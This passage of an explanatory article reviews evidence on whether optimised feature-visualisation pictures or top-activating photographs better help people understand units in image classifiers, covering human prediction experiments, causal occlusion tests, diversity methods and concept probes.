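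The theorem describes the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised pictures, since much the same argument applies to the few photographs that excite a unit most. Experiments are needed to find out whether either kind of image helps with real units.

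### Testing people's predictions

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two photographs would activate a channel of Inception-V1 more. One photograph was among those that activate the channel most and the other among those that activate it least. Participants also saw reference images for that channel, either optimised pictures or other photographs with extreme activations.

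Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, and people with no reference images did little better. Accuracy was 82 per cent with optimised pictures and 92 per cent with photographs. People were also nearly four seconds faster with photographs, and more confident. Those who knew this kind of network well did no better than others, and choosing channels with especially clear pictures made no significant difference. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65 per cent for an optimised picture and 73 per cent for a photograph.

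Photographs have an advantage in this task, because the reference and test images come from the extremes of the same dataset, and people can match them by general resemblance. But someone who uses the pictures to understand a classifier wants to do this same task.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine image models. They made optimised pictures for seven of the models, leaving out the two vision transformers because they did not trust the available method. Photographs helped more than optimised pictures did in all seven. Adversarial training, which also makes metamers easier to recognise, made the optimised pictures for a ResNet50 significantly more useful, but photographs still helped far more.

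They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by choosing test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with optimised pictures fell close to 50 per cent, and photographs also became much less helpful. This is the most direct evidence on ordinary inputs. People can use both kinds of picture to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, but they learn little about the other 99 per cent.

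Better pictures may narrow the gap. In a similar test in 2025, Görgün and colleagues asked 42 people about nine inner units of ResNet50. People chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with *VITAL*, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the older preconditioned search. If each person judged three units per method, which would fit the percentages, the lead over MACO is eight answers out of 126. Görgün and colleagues report no result for photographs, so the test does not establish whether *VITAL* pictures are better than the photographs the method starts from.

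For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from photographs that strongly activate the unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to predict (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). The relationship was weaker over the whole search, and another measure of straightness showed no significant relationship, so they call the evidence preliminary.

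### Causes and correlates

According to *Feature Visualization*, optimised pictures are useful because they separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs that excite a unit might all show dogs' faces when the unit responds only to the eyes. A search that starts from noise should add the rest of the face only if that raises the activation. Defenders of optimisation do not claim that the pictures resemble photographs.

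Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image is covered. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1 and put a grey or coloured square on each, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

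Five groups of 50 people each saw a different kind of reference:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and pictures, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The optimised pictures helped, but no more than the alternatives did. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so a lack of effort or training does not explain the low scores. A rule that ignores the unit and chooses the copy in which the most prominent object is still visible was right 63 per cent of the time.

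The experiment covered 18 units and one size of square, and a square may hide both a cause and its surroundings, so the pictures might do better in a finer test. But there is reason to expect that causes found by optimisation will not always carry over to photographs. Each change the search makes by following the unit's gradient is a real cause of the unit's response at that point in the search, but it may not be one on ordinary inputs. In the example at the start of this section, raising x₂ raises the activation only after x₁ has gone far beyond its ordinary range.

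### One picture for several kinds of input

A unit can respond to several different things, and a single maximum shows only one of them. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of x₁ and 0.9x₂. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives the highest activation, which is 1. The input (0, 1) gives 0.9 and is a local maximum. Some random starts will lead to it, but a researcher who keeps only the strongest result won't see from it that the unit also responds to x₂.

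*Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose single optimised picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. When the optimisation also rewarded differences between pictures, some of the results had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activate the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

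The reward works on a table G for each picture. The entry for channels i and j multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

The search lowers the cosine similarity between the tables of different pictures. Because G sums over positions, moving a pattern to another place changes G very little. If two pictures each activate only one channel, and the channels are different, their similarity is 0, the lowest possible when activations are not negative.

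This method does not separate the kinds of input cleanly. For a unit that responds to balls, it mixed several types of ball instead of giving one picture of footballs and another of golf balls. Grouping photographs first can separate the kinds better. Görgün and colleagues divided the training photographs of three classes into ten groups each and made a picture from the 50 photographs nearest to each group's centre. The pictures covered different varieties of the same class. Diversity alone does not close the gap with photographs, which remained in the experiment with covered squares even though people saw nine diverse pictures for each unit.

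Diverse optimised pictures still show only inputs that the unit responds to strongly. Researchers can instead sort photographs by activation and sample them at every level, from barely active to the maximum. One example from the middle of the input range is enough to distinguish the units f₁ and f₂ above. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, cite earlier advice to show images from a variety of activation levels so that extreme ones are not over-represented.

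Visualisation can be useful even if it does not predict responses precisely. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the direction in ResNet50's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "horse". Ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time. Probes trained without any examples of the concept, only on images that an ordinary probe had mistaken for it, still scored 74 per cent, so a high score does not prove that a probe has found the concept. The researchers therefore visualised the directions to see what the probes had learned. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this exploratory approach, in which researchers use a picture to suggest what a unit or direction might respond to, then test the suggestion with other methods, including photographs.
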